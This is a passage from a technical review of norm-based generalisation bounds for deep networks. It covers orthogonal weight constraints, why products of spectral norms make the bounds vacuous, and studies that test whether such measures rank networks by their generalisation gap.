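Jia and colleagues first compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with two 20-layer networks, a plain convolutional network and a ResNet. The ResNet has the same layers plus skip connections that add the input of each pair of layers to its output. They trained the networks for 160 epochs, with ε = 0.05 for clipping.

| Training method | Test error, plain network | Test error, ResNet | Seconds per step, plain network |
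|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 16.68% | 10.27% | 0.070 |
| Exact orthogonality | 10.85% | 9.03% | 0.203 |
| Soft penalty | 10.39% | 8.91% | 0.093 |
| SRIP penalty | 10.67% | 8.72% | 0.076 |
| Clipping | 11.41% | 8.76% | 0.072 |

All four constraints reduced the error, and clipping added only about 2% to the time per step. The differences among the four are mostly small, and the paper reports a single error rate for each, so their ranking is weak evidence that one is better than another. All versions, including the baseline, used degenerate batch normalisation, and the baseline might have done better with ordinary batch normalisation.

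A second comparison used a 68-layer ResNet and five runs per setting. The mean error fell from 6.43% with ordinary training to 5.88% with clipping and bounded batch normalisation. The standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.07 percentage points, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

For larger networks, Jia and colleagues widened the band to ε = 0.5, which allows singular values from 0.67 to 1.5. These are the test errors without and with the two methods:

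| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 56 layers | 5.68% → 5.28% | 27.71% → 26.47% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.78% → 3.24% | 20.02% → 18.75% |
| ResNeXt | 4.12% → 3.33% | 20.65% → 16.94% |

The gains were smaller on ImageNet. The error fell from 21.00% to 20.74% for a 152-layer ResNet, from 22.32% to 21.80% for a DenseNet, and from 19.39% to 18.89% for a ResNeXt.

The ResNeXt gained more from the constraint when Jia and colleagues trained it on a half, a fifth or a tenth of ImageNet. This would be expected if the constraint reduces the generalisation gap, which tends to be larger when data are scarce. However, a smaller training set also means fewer gradient steps for the same number of epochs, so a method that speeds up training would also help more on the smaller sets.

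### What the clipping permits

Jia and colleagues do not calculate their bound for any of these networks. They also report errors only on test or validation images. Without the training errors, we cannot work out the generalisation gap.

With ε = 0.05 and 20 layers, clipping allows ∏σ_max to reach 1.05^20, or 2.65. The formula then gives δ = 3.3b, so even this narrow band allows δ to exceed 2b, the greatest possible distance between two inputs. With ε = 0.5 and 56 layers, ∏σ_max can reach about 7 × 10^9.

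That last figure leaves out the skip connections. A ResNet block adds its input to the output of two layers, so it can stretch a distance by a factor of up to 1 + 1.5², or 3.25. The 56-layer network has 27 such blocks and two other layers, so it can stretch a distance by a factor of up to about 1.5 × 10^14. Even with every singular value equal to 1, the limit is 2^27, or 134 million. A block could also cancel its input completely, so the singular values don't guarantee a minimum stretch either.

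These figures are limits for the clipped matrices alone and leave out batch normalisation and overlapping filters. The trained networks may have stretched distances far less, but Jia and colleagues do not report how much they did. The results therefore support the training method, but they don't show that δ was small or that the bound explains the gains.

### Easier optimisation as an explanation

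A method can lower the test error by lowering the training error, with no change in the gap. The 2016 analysis by Jia shows how orthogonal weights could do this. Take a linear network with two layers whose principal directions line up. Suppose that the layers stretch one direction by s and t, and that the data require a total stretch of c. The loss along this direction is ½(c − st)², and gradient descent changes s at a rate proportional to

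(c − st) · t

If t is close to zero, s barely changes, however large the network's error is. With more layers, the rate at which s changes depends on the product of the stretches in all the other layers. In a 20-layer network where each of the other 19 layers shrinks the direction to 0.8, learning is slower by a factor of about 70. If those 19 stretches are instead at the lower end of the band for ε = 0.05, the factor is 2.5.

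The comparison of the 20-layer networks fits this explanation well, because the orthogonality constraints helped more in the network that was harder to train. They lowered the error of the plain network by 5.3 to 6.3 points, but that of the ResNet by only 1.2 to 1.6. Skip connections also make deep networks easier to train, and adding them to the plain network without any constraint lowered the error by 6.4 points.

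Jia and colleagues reply that benefits for optimisation do not explain a gain in test accuracy. But those benefits would explain the gain if ordinary training had ended with a higher training error, which is quite possible for a plain 20-layer network with a test error of 16.68%. The training errors that would settle this are missing.

Bansal and colleagues found that orthogonality penalties made training faster and more stable at first, but lowered the final accuracy when used instead of weight decay throughout training. They therefore reduced the penalty coefficient λ in stages and set it to zero after 120 epochs. The penalties raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to 2.31 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the bound, which depends on the singular values at the end of training, when the penalty had become useless or slightly harmful.

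In the 2016 paper, a 38-layer network that started with orthogonal weights and trained without clipping ended up with widely spread singular values. It still classified reasonably well, though not as well as the clipped version.

A ReLU layer can preserve distances exactly within each linear region. Massucco and colleagues use the layer x − 2Bᵀ·ReLU(Bx + b), where B is an orthogonal matrix and b is the bias. This layer reflects its input, reversing the directions that belong to active units and leaving the others unchanged. Networks of such layers trained reliably on handwritten digits at depths from 5 to 200, which is further evidence for the optimisation explanation.

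Reducing a network's sensitivity may still improve generalisation in some cases. In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) penalised the spectral norm of the whole network's Jacobian at each training example. They estimated it by sending a random vector forwards then backwards through the network while keeping the same units active. On CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, networks trained this way generalised better than those trained with a penalty on each layer's spectral norm. If the lower sensitivity is responsible, constraining the singular values of individual layers is a crude way to achieve it.

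### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Reducing overfitting is still one reason to train with orthogonal weights. *Splitting and Alternating Minimization Methods for Training Orthogonal Deep Feedforward Networks* (2026) proposes new training algorithms for this reason. *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) compares four optimisers on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, but all four enforce orthogonality, so the comparison does not test whether orthogonality helps.

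Much of the recent work aims instead to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change the predicted label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, if the Lipschitz constant is known, the margin from a single run of the network gives this guarantee. They stress that the guarantee concerns stability and not correctness, since a network can give the same wrong label to every input in a neighbourhood. *LipNeXt* (2026) trains orthogonal matrices directly and extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it beats earlier certified networks in both ordinary and guaranteed accuracy, but that comparison doesn't show an advantage over unconstrained training.

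In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared several constraints with ordinary weight decay on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network. Three methods that limit the largest singular values without raising the small ones came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy. Pushing all singular values towards 1 came only within four points. Raising the small singular values brought no benefit, at least in this experiment. The researchers also trained two networks with the same accuracy, about 45%, whose Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8.

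Their results for transformers, the architecture behind language models, show that a small Lipschitz bound can greatly reduce accuracy. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound grow to 10^264. Yet the largest activation they measured in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the network stayed far from the worst case that the bound allows.

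Limits on the weights can still improve language models. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, fixed the Frobenius or spectral norm of each constrained matrix in models with 240 million to 1.2 billion parameters. These models reached a lower validation loss than models trained with the Muon optimiser and no constraint. In a 330-million-parameter model without the usual trainable normalisation layers, the best loss was 2.739 with the constraint and 2.813 without it.

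An and colleagues attribute the gains to training dynamics, such as a steadier ratio of update size to weight size. Language models usually train on most of their text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit, and a lower validation loss mostly reflects better optimisation.

They also varied the fixed norm. In a 600-million-parameter model with the usual normalisation layers, a fivefold increase in the spectral norm of every constrained matrix changed the validation perplexity only from 15.31 to 15.29. For ten matrices, the same increase multiplies the product of spectral norms by almost ten million.

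## How far the bounds lie above the measured gap, and where the excess arises

The product of spectral norms can grow with almost no effect on a network's predictions, so bounds that contain it can lie far above the measured gaps.

### The measured values

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU networks with nine hidden layers on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first two hidden layers had 2,048 units each, and the other seven shared a width between 64 and 4,096. After 200 epochs, every network misclassified at most 0.02% of its training images. These are the results for four of the seven widths:

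| Width | Number of weights | Measured gap | Bound of Bartlett and colleagues | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 0.0205 | 3.1 × 10^15 | 9.3 × 10^8 |
| 256 | 6.7 million | 0.0191 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 1,024 | 14 million | 0.0215 | 4.8 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^9 |
| 4,096 | 115 million | 0.0210 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^10 |

Li and Xu describe the fourth column only as "computed with margin normalization", so its exact scale is unclear. It may be the finished bound on the gap, or it may be a complexity, like the VC dimension beside it, that still has to be divided by the 60,000 training images under a square root. Even in the second case, the bound for the narrowest network is about 230,000, ten million times the measured gap, so the bound is vacuous on either reading.

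The formula that Li and Xu quote for this bound also omits constants and logarithmic factors, which would multiply the main term by about 7,000 for networks of this size.

Small errors in each layer can produce bounds this large because they multiply. The networks have ten weight matrices, and overestimating the effect of each by a factor of 5 turns a gap of 0.02 into a bound of about 200,000.

### Stretches that do not line up

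The product of spectral norms equals the true stretch only if the layers' most-stretched directions line up. For two layers that each have singular values 2 and 0.2, with a rotation of the plane between them, the product is 4 whatever the angle. The spectral norm of the combined map is 4 without a rotation, but falls to 2.9 at 45°, 2.1 at 60° and 0.4 at 90°.

Depth makes the difference much larger. If a layer with these singular values receives a direction at random, the geometric mean of its stretch is exactly the average of the two values, 1.1. After 20 such layers with independent random rotations between them, a typical stretch is therefore

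1.1^20 ≈ 6.7

while the product of the spectral norms is 2^20, or about a million. Even the direction that the whole network stretches most typically grows only about 13-fold. Individual draws often differ from this by a factor of ten or more, but they very rarely come near a million.

Training does not leave the layers randomly oriented, however, and it can align them. Ledent and colleagues use a known result about linear networks with L layers. Among all the weights that produce a given overall map, those with the smallest sum of squares give each layer singular values equal to the L-th roots of the map's singular values. The product of the layers' spectral norms then equals the spectral norm of the whole network. Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, so in a linear network it favours weights for which this source of excess disappears.

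### Units that the ReLU switches off

The Jacobian of a ReLU network contains only the weights of the units that are active at a given input. The product of spectral norms uses the full weight matrices, so it also includes the weights of inactive units.

An untrained network shows how much this can matter. A common way to initialise a ReLU layer with n inputs and n units is to draw every weight at random with variance 2/n. Such a layer multiplies the length of a typical vector by √2, about 1.41. About half of the units are then inactive, which removes half of the squared length, so a small difference between two inputs typically keeps its length. The spectral norm of the weight matrix is about 2√2, or 2.83. Over 20 layers, the product of the spectral norms is

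(2√2)^20 = 2^30 ≈ 1 billion

for a network that typically stretches differences by a factor of about 1. Of this excess, 2^20 comes from directions that do not line up and 2^10 from units that the ReLU switches off.

Johansson and colleagues compared the product with the exact spectral norm of the Jacobian in LeNet, a small convolutional network. Even their quick estimates, which need only a few passes through the network, were much closer to the exact norm than the product was. Penalising the Jacobian's norm instead of the layers' norms clearly raised test accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, from 95.72% to 96.61%. On CIFAR-10 the gain, from 89.37% to 90.20%, was little more than one standard deviation.

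### Inputs that never occur

Even the exact Lipschitz constant of a network can be far too large, because it covers all inputs. Suppose the pixels of an image lie between 0 and 1, and one unit in the first layer has a weight of −1 for each of 784 pixels and no bias. This unit is inactive for every image, so deleting it would change no prediction. Yet its row of weights has length 28, so the spectral norm of the layer is at least 28. If later layers use the unit's output, the Lipschitz constant can also be large, because an input with negative pixels would activate the unit.

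A *local* Lipschitz constant avoids this problem but is harder to compute. Sokolić and colleagues use one such constant, the largest Jacobian norm near the data. Li and Xu still use the product of spectral norms in place of local constants when they evaluate their bound, although they note that existing verification tools can compute much sharper values.

A generalisation bound also has to cover new inputs. One can measure the Jacobian or the length of the activations at every training example, but a new input could produce much larger values, so one cannot simply insert the measured values into the formula of Bartlett and colleagues.

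### Loss augmentation

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, solve this problem by changing the loss. They set limits on the length of each layer's activations and on the norm of the Jacobian between each pair of layers. The augmented loss equals the ordinary loss when the network stays within these limits on an input, and rises to its maximum when the network exceeds them.

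This has three consequences:

- The augmented loss is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the ordinary expected loss.
- If the limits are the largest values measured on the training data, the two losses agree on every training example.
- Where the activations or Jacobians would be large, the augmented loss is already at its maximum and barely changes. The covering argument can therefore use the limits in place of products of spectral norms.

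Ledent and colleagues apply the method to activations only. In the older bounds, the term for each layer contains B·P, the greatest input length times the product of all the spectral norms. In the augmented version, the term for layer i contains

(greatest measured length of the activations entering layer i) · σ_max(W_i) · … · σ_max(W_L)

The measured length of the activations replaces the spectral norms of the earlier layers, but the norms of layer i and all later layers still multiply. Suppose 20 layers each have spectral norm 2 and the activations keep a length of 1 throughout. The factor for the last layer falls from about a million to 2, and the factor for the eleventh falls to 1,024, but the factor for the first layer remains about a million. Measuring activations alone therefore doesn't remove the exponential growth with depth.

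The Jacobians in Wei and Ma's method address this remaining part. For 19 layers with singular values 2 and 0.2 and random rotations between them, the norm of the Jacobian is typically about 12, whereas the product of spectral norms is 524,288. If the measured activations and Jacobians stay moderate as depth increases, the bound no longer grows exponentially. The method needs a more complicated loss, as Wei and Ma acknowledge. Because this augmented loss depends on many intermediate quantities at once, they had to extend the covering argument from layers in sequence to general computational graphs.

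### Noise that does not grow

The PAC-Bayes proof of Neyshabur and colleagues also uses the product of spectral norms to bound how much random noise in the weights can change the output, but random noise almost never changes it that much.

A layer with one singular value of 2 and 999 singular values of 0.2 doubles a signal that lies along the direction of its largest singular value. Random noise is spread over all 1,000 directions, so the layer shrinks it to about 0.21 of its length. Relative to the signal, the noise becomes almost ten times smaller in a single layer. The product of spectral norms can therefore estimate the growth of the signal quite well and still greatly overestimate the effect of errors in the weights.

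Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, use this *noise stability* to derive a generalisation bound. They use a random procedure to approximate each weight matrix with relatively few numbers. The approximation error behaves like random noise, so a noise-stable network gives nearly the same outputs after compression. Because the compressed network has few effective parameters, a simple counting argument bounds its error on new data.

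The number of parameters needed depends on two ratios measured on the training data. The first, the *layer cushion*, compares the length of a layer's output with the Frobenius norm of its weights times the length of its input. The second is a similar ratio for the Jacobians between layers. The final bound replaces B·P with the largest output on the training data. But the guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the one that training produced. Ledent and colleagues list compression among the techniques that have led to non-vacuous bounds for practical architectures.

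Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, obtain a guarantee for the original network rather than a noisy or compressed version of it. They measure how strongly the network amplifies noise on the training data, then prove, layer by layer, that a network that resists noise on the training data also resists it on most new data. These measurements replace the product of spectral norms in the bound, which is why Nagarajan calls such bounds "exponentially tighter".

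The remaining difficulty is that a ReLU network's Jacobian jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore assume that no unit's input to its ReLU is too close to zero on the training data, and their bound grows as the smallest magnitude among these inputs shrinks. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units has 600 million such inputs on 60,000 images. If they follow a standard normal distribution, the smallest magnitude is about 2 × 10^−9, and its reciprocal is about half a billion. The bound avoids a factor exponential in depth but gains this large one. This is a clear improvement for very deep networks, but the bound is still vacuous unless a further argument can exclude the inputs closest to zero.

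### Factors of depth and width

Covering a network one layer at a time introduces factors besides the product of spectral norms. Part of the dependence on width comes from switching between two measures of distance. Ledent and colleagues cover each layer's outputs so that every coordinate is within ε of a centre, but the next layer's spectral norm applies to the Euclidean length of the error. An error of ε in each of n coordinates has length ε√n, so each switch can introduce a factor of √n, which is 64 for a layer of 4,096 units.

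Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, compare what a single layer contributes to different bounds when all spectral norms are 1 and all nonzero weights have the same size. Let the layer have width n and h nonzero weights. Leaving out constants, logarithms and depth, the contributions are as follows, with numbers for n = 1,000, h = 100,000 and 50,000 training examples:

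| Bound | Contribution of the layer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all weights | √(n²/m) | 4.5 |
| Bartlett and colleagues; Neyshabur and colleagues | √(hn/m) | 45 |
| Counting only active units, with 200 active | √(200h/m) | 20 |
| Counting only nonzero weights | √(h/m) | 1.4 |

Both norm-based bounds are ten times larger here than a bound that counts all the weights, even though the product of spectral norms contributes as little as it can. Every value in the table exceeds 1, and the excess comes from one layer.

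The third row shows a fix by Muthukumar and Sulam (2023). They replace the width n with the largest number of units active in any layer for any training example, and each spectral norm with the largest norm of any submatrix of that size. This accounts for some of what the ReLU removes, but only if the inactive units are far from switching on. If an inactive unit is close to switching on for a training example, that example adds to the training loss in their bound.

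In the formula of Bartlett and colleagues, the sum over layers contains everything except the inputs, the margin and the product P. For Li and Xu's narrowest network, with reference matrices of zero, this sum contributes a factor of at most about 8,000, whatever the weights. If their reported value of 3.1 × 10^15 is a squared quantity, the contribution is at most 8,000², or about 64 million. Unless the reported value includes the large constants, the remaining factor of at least about 50 million must come from a large product of spectral norms, together with inputs with large norms and small margins.

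### Convolutions

Confusing a convolutional layer's *filter matrix*, which Jia and colleagues clip, with the matrix of its actual linear map can make a bound wrong or needlessly large. Ledent and colleagues call the matrix of the linear map op(A), where A is the filter matrix. It has a separate row for each filter at each position in the image, so it contains the same weights many times.

The spectral norm of the filter matrix is too small to serve as a Lipschitz constant. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to up to nine patches. The squared lengths of all the patches therefore add up to at most nine times the squared length of the image, which gives

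σ_max(op(A)) ≤ 3 · σ_max(A)

The 3 × 3 filter with nine equal weights comes close to this limit on a uniform image. Over 20 layers, using the filter matrix could make the product up to 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) times too small, and the result would no longer be a valid bound.

The other norm in the formula is inflated if it is computed from op(A). If a layer applies its filters at 1,024 positions, the sum of the row lengths of op(A) is about 1,024 times that of the filter matrix, although op(A) only repeats the same weights. Ledent and colleagues use op(A) for the spectral norms and the filter matrix for the second norm, so their bound counts each weight once. The bound still grows with the number of positions, but at most as its fourth root, which is 5.7 for 1,024 positions.

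Their augmented version also uses the largest Euclidean norm of any patch of activations instead of the norm of the whole feature map. If the activations have similar sizes everywhere, a 3 × 3 patch has about one eleventh the norm of a map with 1,024 positions. This advantage shrinks if a few patches contain most of the activation.

### Which bounds remain vacuous

Ledent and colleagues tested loss augmentation on MNIST, using networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 units. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each nonlinear layer and chose the strongest weight decay that still allowed 90% accuracy. They compare the bounds with and without augmentation and report that using measured activations often lowers them substantially, because the product of spectral norms is usually much larger than the activations. Their bounds also grow less with width than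 competing bounds, while the measured gap stays about the same.

These plots leave out all constants and logarithms, as is common in this literature, so they can show which formula is smaller but their values are not guaranteed bounds on the gap. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the researchers constrained every weight matrix to a spectral norm of 1 during training, which removes the main source of excess. Even so, they acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

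Nong and Ledent later applied loss augmentation to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Their bound combines a part based on norms with a part that counts nonzero weights, and they choose the best balance for each layer after training. With augmentation, the best balance moved towards the norm-based part, which suggests that using measured activations made it more competitive. They still describe the bounds as vacuous at realistic scale for large and deep architectures. In their view, all bounds based on uniform convergence share this limitation unless they use data-dependent priors.

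If their bound relies entirely on counting, its main term is √(L·s/m), where L is the number of layers, s is the number of nonzero weights in the whole network, and m is the number of training images. With eight layers and 50,000 training images, this term is below 1 only if s is less than 6,250, even ignoring constants and logarithms. A single layer with 400 inputs and 400 units, the narrowest width in their experiments, has 160,000 weights.

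## Whether the bounds rank networks correctly

A bound can lie far above every measured gap and still be higher for networks that generalise worse. It would then identify what makes one network generalise better than another, with only its scale wrong. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, describe this kind of argument as a standard reply to the objection that a bound is vacuous.

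The four MNIST networks of Li and Xu give this defence only weak support. In five of the six pairs, the network with the higher spectral-norm bound also has the larger gap. But the gaps differ by at most 0.24 percentage points, and an error rate of 2% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.14 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. A convincing test needs many networks whose gaps differ by more than this noise.

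### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested their bound on AlexNet in 2017. They used plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 on every dataset, and turned off weight decay and batch normalisation so that neither would confound the comparison.

On CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms and the generalisation gap were both larger when networks were trained on random labels than on true ones. The length of the whole weight vector did not follow the gap in this way.

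The main term of the theorem is small when the margins are large compared with ‖X‖·R/m, where R is the spectral complexity. Bartlett and colleagues therefore divided the margin of every training example by this quantity. The margins for true and random labels had similar distributions before the division, but those for true labels were clearly larger afterwards. MNIST had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10, which is consistent with MNIST being easier, and MNIST with random labels had slightly smaller ones than CIFAR-10 with random labels. By this measure, CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, which the researchers consider consistent with the network's large test error on CIFAR-100. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins, and it usually has only a small effect on test error.

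This is a success, since a complexity measure that ignores the weights cannot distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. But the test is easy, because a network has to memorise random labels one by one, which may require larger weights. A measure could reflect this difference and still be useless for comparing two networks trained on the same true labels.

### The first large comparison

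Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made such comparisons on a large scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss could have predicted the generalisation gap. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks, which they used to evaluate about 40 measures.

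Their first score is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking. For the four networks of Li and Xu, the bound orders five of the six pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A measure can get a good τ by reflecting only one setting. In these experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and ranked networks of equal depth at random would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then averaged the results for each setting and across the seven settings. On this second score, Ψ, the depth-only measure scores only 0.11.

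The last two measures in the table below are the *path norm* and *sharpness*. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Sharpness is high if small changes to the weights can greatly increase the training error. The version in the table scales the changes to the size of each weight.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Score when only depth changes |
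|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Frobenius distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The spectral-norm bound, which is similar to the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, put about 77% of the pairs of networks in the wrong order. Its score was negative for all seven settings, from −0.073 for weight decay to −0.908 for depth.

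The result for depth is almost the same as for the number of weights. Deeper networks usually had smaller gaps in this experiment, but they also have more spectral norms to multiply. The score for dropout was −0.762. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but here it was associated with larger norms.

The bound used the initial weights as reference matrices. Replacing them with zero improved both scores, but both stayed negative. Testing different parts of the formula separately did not help either. These results don't contradict the theorem, because bounds of 10^15 for one network and 10^16 for another are both true whichever network has the larger gap.

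Jiang and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may not be enough to capture a network's capacity. The bound of Jia and colleagues also uses the smallest ones, but they have no effect when ∏σ_max is at least 2, because the formula for δ then reduces to 2b·(∏σ_max − 1). For such networks, δ gives the same ranking as the product of spectral norms.

### What an average can hide

Dziugaite and colleagues built on this study but objected to its use of averages. Suppose a measure is right in nine comparisons out of ten but always wrong when the depth increases from four layers to five. Its average error is only 10%, but it cannot explain the effect of depth.

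They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. An *environment* in their study is two configurations that differ in one setting. Each configuration is trained with ten random seeds, so an environment contains 100 pairs. A measure's *sign-error* is the share of these pairs that it puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation gaps differ more. Its *robust sign-error* is its largest sign-error across all environments.

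Each of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was always wrong. This criterion is severe, because a measure can fail it on a single unusual environment. But when only depth changed, many measures failed in most environments. The product of spectral norms also did poorly on average, as in the earlier study.

The results for individual settings explain some of the failures:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the number of examples m grew. But in a bound of the form √(C/m), C depends on the trained weights and can grow faster than m. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms therefore increased with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
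- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after Dziugaite and colleagues removed those in which the gaps differed by no more than the noise. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such cases, so their scores for width partly reflect random differences.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better here than the others. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the spectral-norm bound had scored −0.665 for the same setting. Most of their networks used dropout, while those of Dziugaite and colleagues did not, so the conclusion may depend on which networks one compares.

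A norm can be useful in a bound without affecting generalisation, as in the simpler case of a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x. Doubling w changes no label, so the error rate cannot depend on the length of w. Yet a valid bound for support vector machines grows with this length. The bound is informative because w is chosen as the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The length of w is then 1 divided by the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, so it reflects how well separated the classes are. Rescaling w after training breaks this connection.

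### Small changes in training

A deep network's norms can also change a lot with little effect on its error. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Changing only the optimiser or the learning rate barely affected the test error.

With momentum gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. When Adam's learning rate was reduced to 0.001, the path norm rose to between 10^5 and 10^6 on small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as the sets grew. The path norm had been one of the better measures in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

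Whether a measure passes the random-label test can also depend on the learning rate. When Zhang and Louis trained networks using momentum gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as they corrupted more labels, but with a rate of 0.1 it rose. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate was enough to reverse the trend.

The appendix contains similar results for spectral measures. Zhang and Louis continued to train a ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.01 after it had fitted all its training images. The spectral-norm distance of its weights from their initial values kept rising with Adam but fell slightly with gradient descent with momentum. The test error stayed about the same in both cases.

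They also compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The product of spectral norms typically differed between two such networks by a factor of about 10^28, the median over six combinations of architecture and dataset. The typical factor was 38 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and about 10^83 for DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST, though even 10^83 is a factor of only about 5 per layer.

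Dividing by the margin, as the theorem requires, left the median at about 10^28, because the margins typically differed by only a factor of 1.2. Random seeds don't explain the spread either, since runs that differed only in the seed had a much smaller spread.

### Two schedules, one predictor

Batch normalisation may account for part of this spread, because it cancels any rescaling of the weights before it. A network is *scale-invariant* if multiplying all its trained weights by any c > 0 leaves the function it computes unchanged. Zhang and Louis proved that two different schedules for training such a network produce the same predictions at every step, although one leads to much larger weights.

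The idea is easiest to see without momentum. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and gradient g(w), one training step replaces w with

(1 − λη)·w − η·g(w)

In a scale-invariant network, weights that are c times larger have a gradient c times smaller, because the same absolute change matters less. Suppose that a second copy of the network has weights c·w. If it trains without weight decay and with a learning rate of c²η/(1 − λη), its next weights are

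c·w − ( c²η / (1 − λη) ) · g(w)/c = ( c / (1 − λη) ) · [ (1 − λη)·w − η·g(w) ]

The expression in square brackets is the first copy's next weight vector. The two copies therefore still compute the same function, but the ratio of their weights has grown from c to c/(1 − λη). Repeating the step makes the second copy's weights grow exponentially relative to the first's, and its learning rate has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − λη)² per step. The full theorem also covers momentum and a range of growth rates.

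With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the second copy's weights are about 148 times larger after 100,000 steps. If the network has 20 trained layers, the product of their spectral norms is 10^43 times larger, although both copies make identical predictions.

In an experiment with a scale-invariant network on MNIST, Zhang and Louis increased the growth rate and saw path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rise by many orders of magnitude, while the test error hardly changed. They did not include spectral measures, but the spectral norm of a matrix grows in proportion to its weights, so a product of spectral norms must rise in the same way.

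However, the theorem does not count against the bound of Bartlett and colleagues in its original setting. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, scaling up the weights also scales up the margins, so with zero reference matrices the bound stays the same. One could also apply the bound to a network with batch normalisation by treating each normalisation as part of its layer, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the growth of the weights. The proof rules out formulas that use the raw weights of a scale-invariant network, but not every bound based on singular values.

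### Corrupted test images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the comparison to test images that differ from the training images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, on images with corruptions such as noise, and on sequences of gradually perturbed images. The bounds discussed so far assume that training and test data come from the same source, so they don't cover the last two cases, although a measure might still rank the networks correctly there.

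These are the average scores over the three architectures, where the gap is always the training accuracy minus the accuracy on the test images in question:

| Measure | Ψ, clean | Ψ, corrupted | Ψ, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.060 | −0.077 | −0.116 |
| Inverse margin | 0.051 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

The scores for the product of spectral norms are slightly negative, but much closer to zero than the −0.434 that Jiang and colleagues found for the spectral-norm bound. One likely reason is that only one of the three architectures varied in depth, and the bound had done worst when depth varied. The average also combines scores of opposite sign. When only weight decay changed, the product scored 0.293 on clean images but −0.178 on corrupted ones.

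Nakai and colleagues did not divide the product by the margin, so their benchmark did not test the full bound. They also computed the spectral norms of convolutional layers from the filter matrices, which can greatly underestimate how much a layer stretches its input. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against this simple measure than against the theorem's formula.

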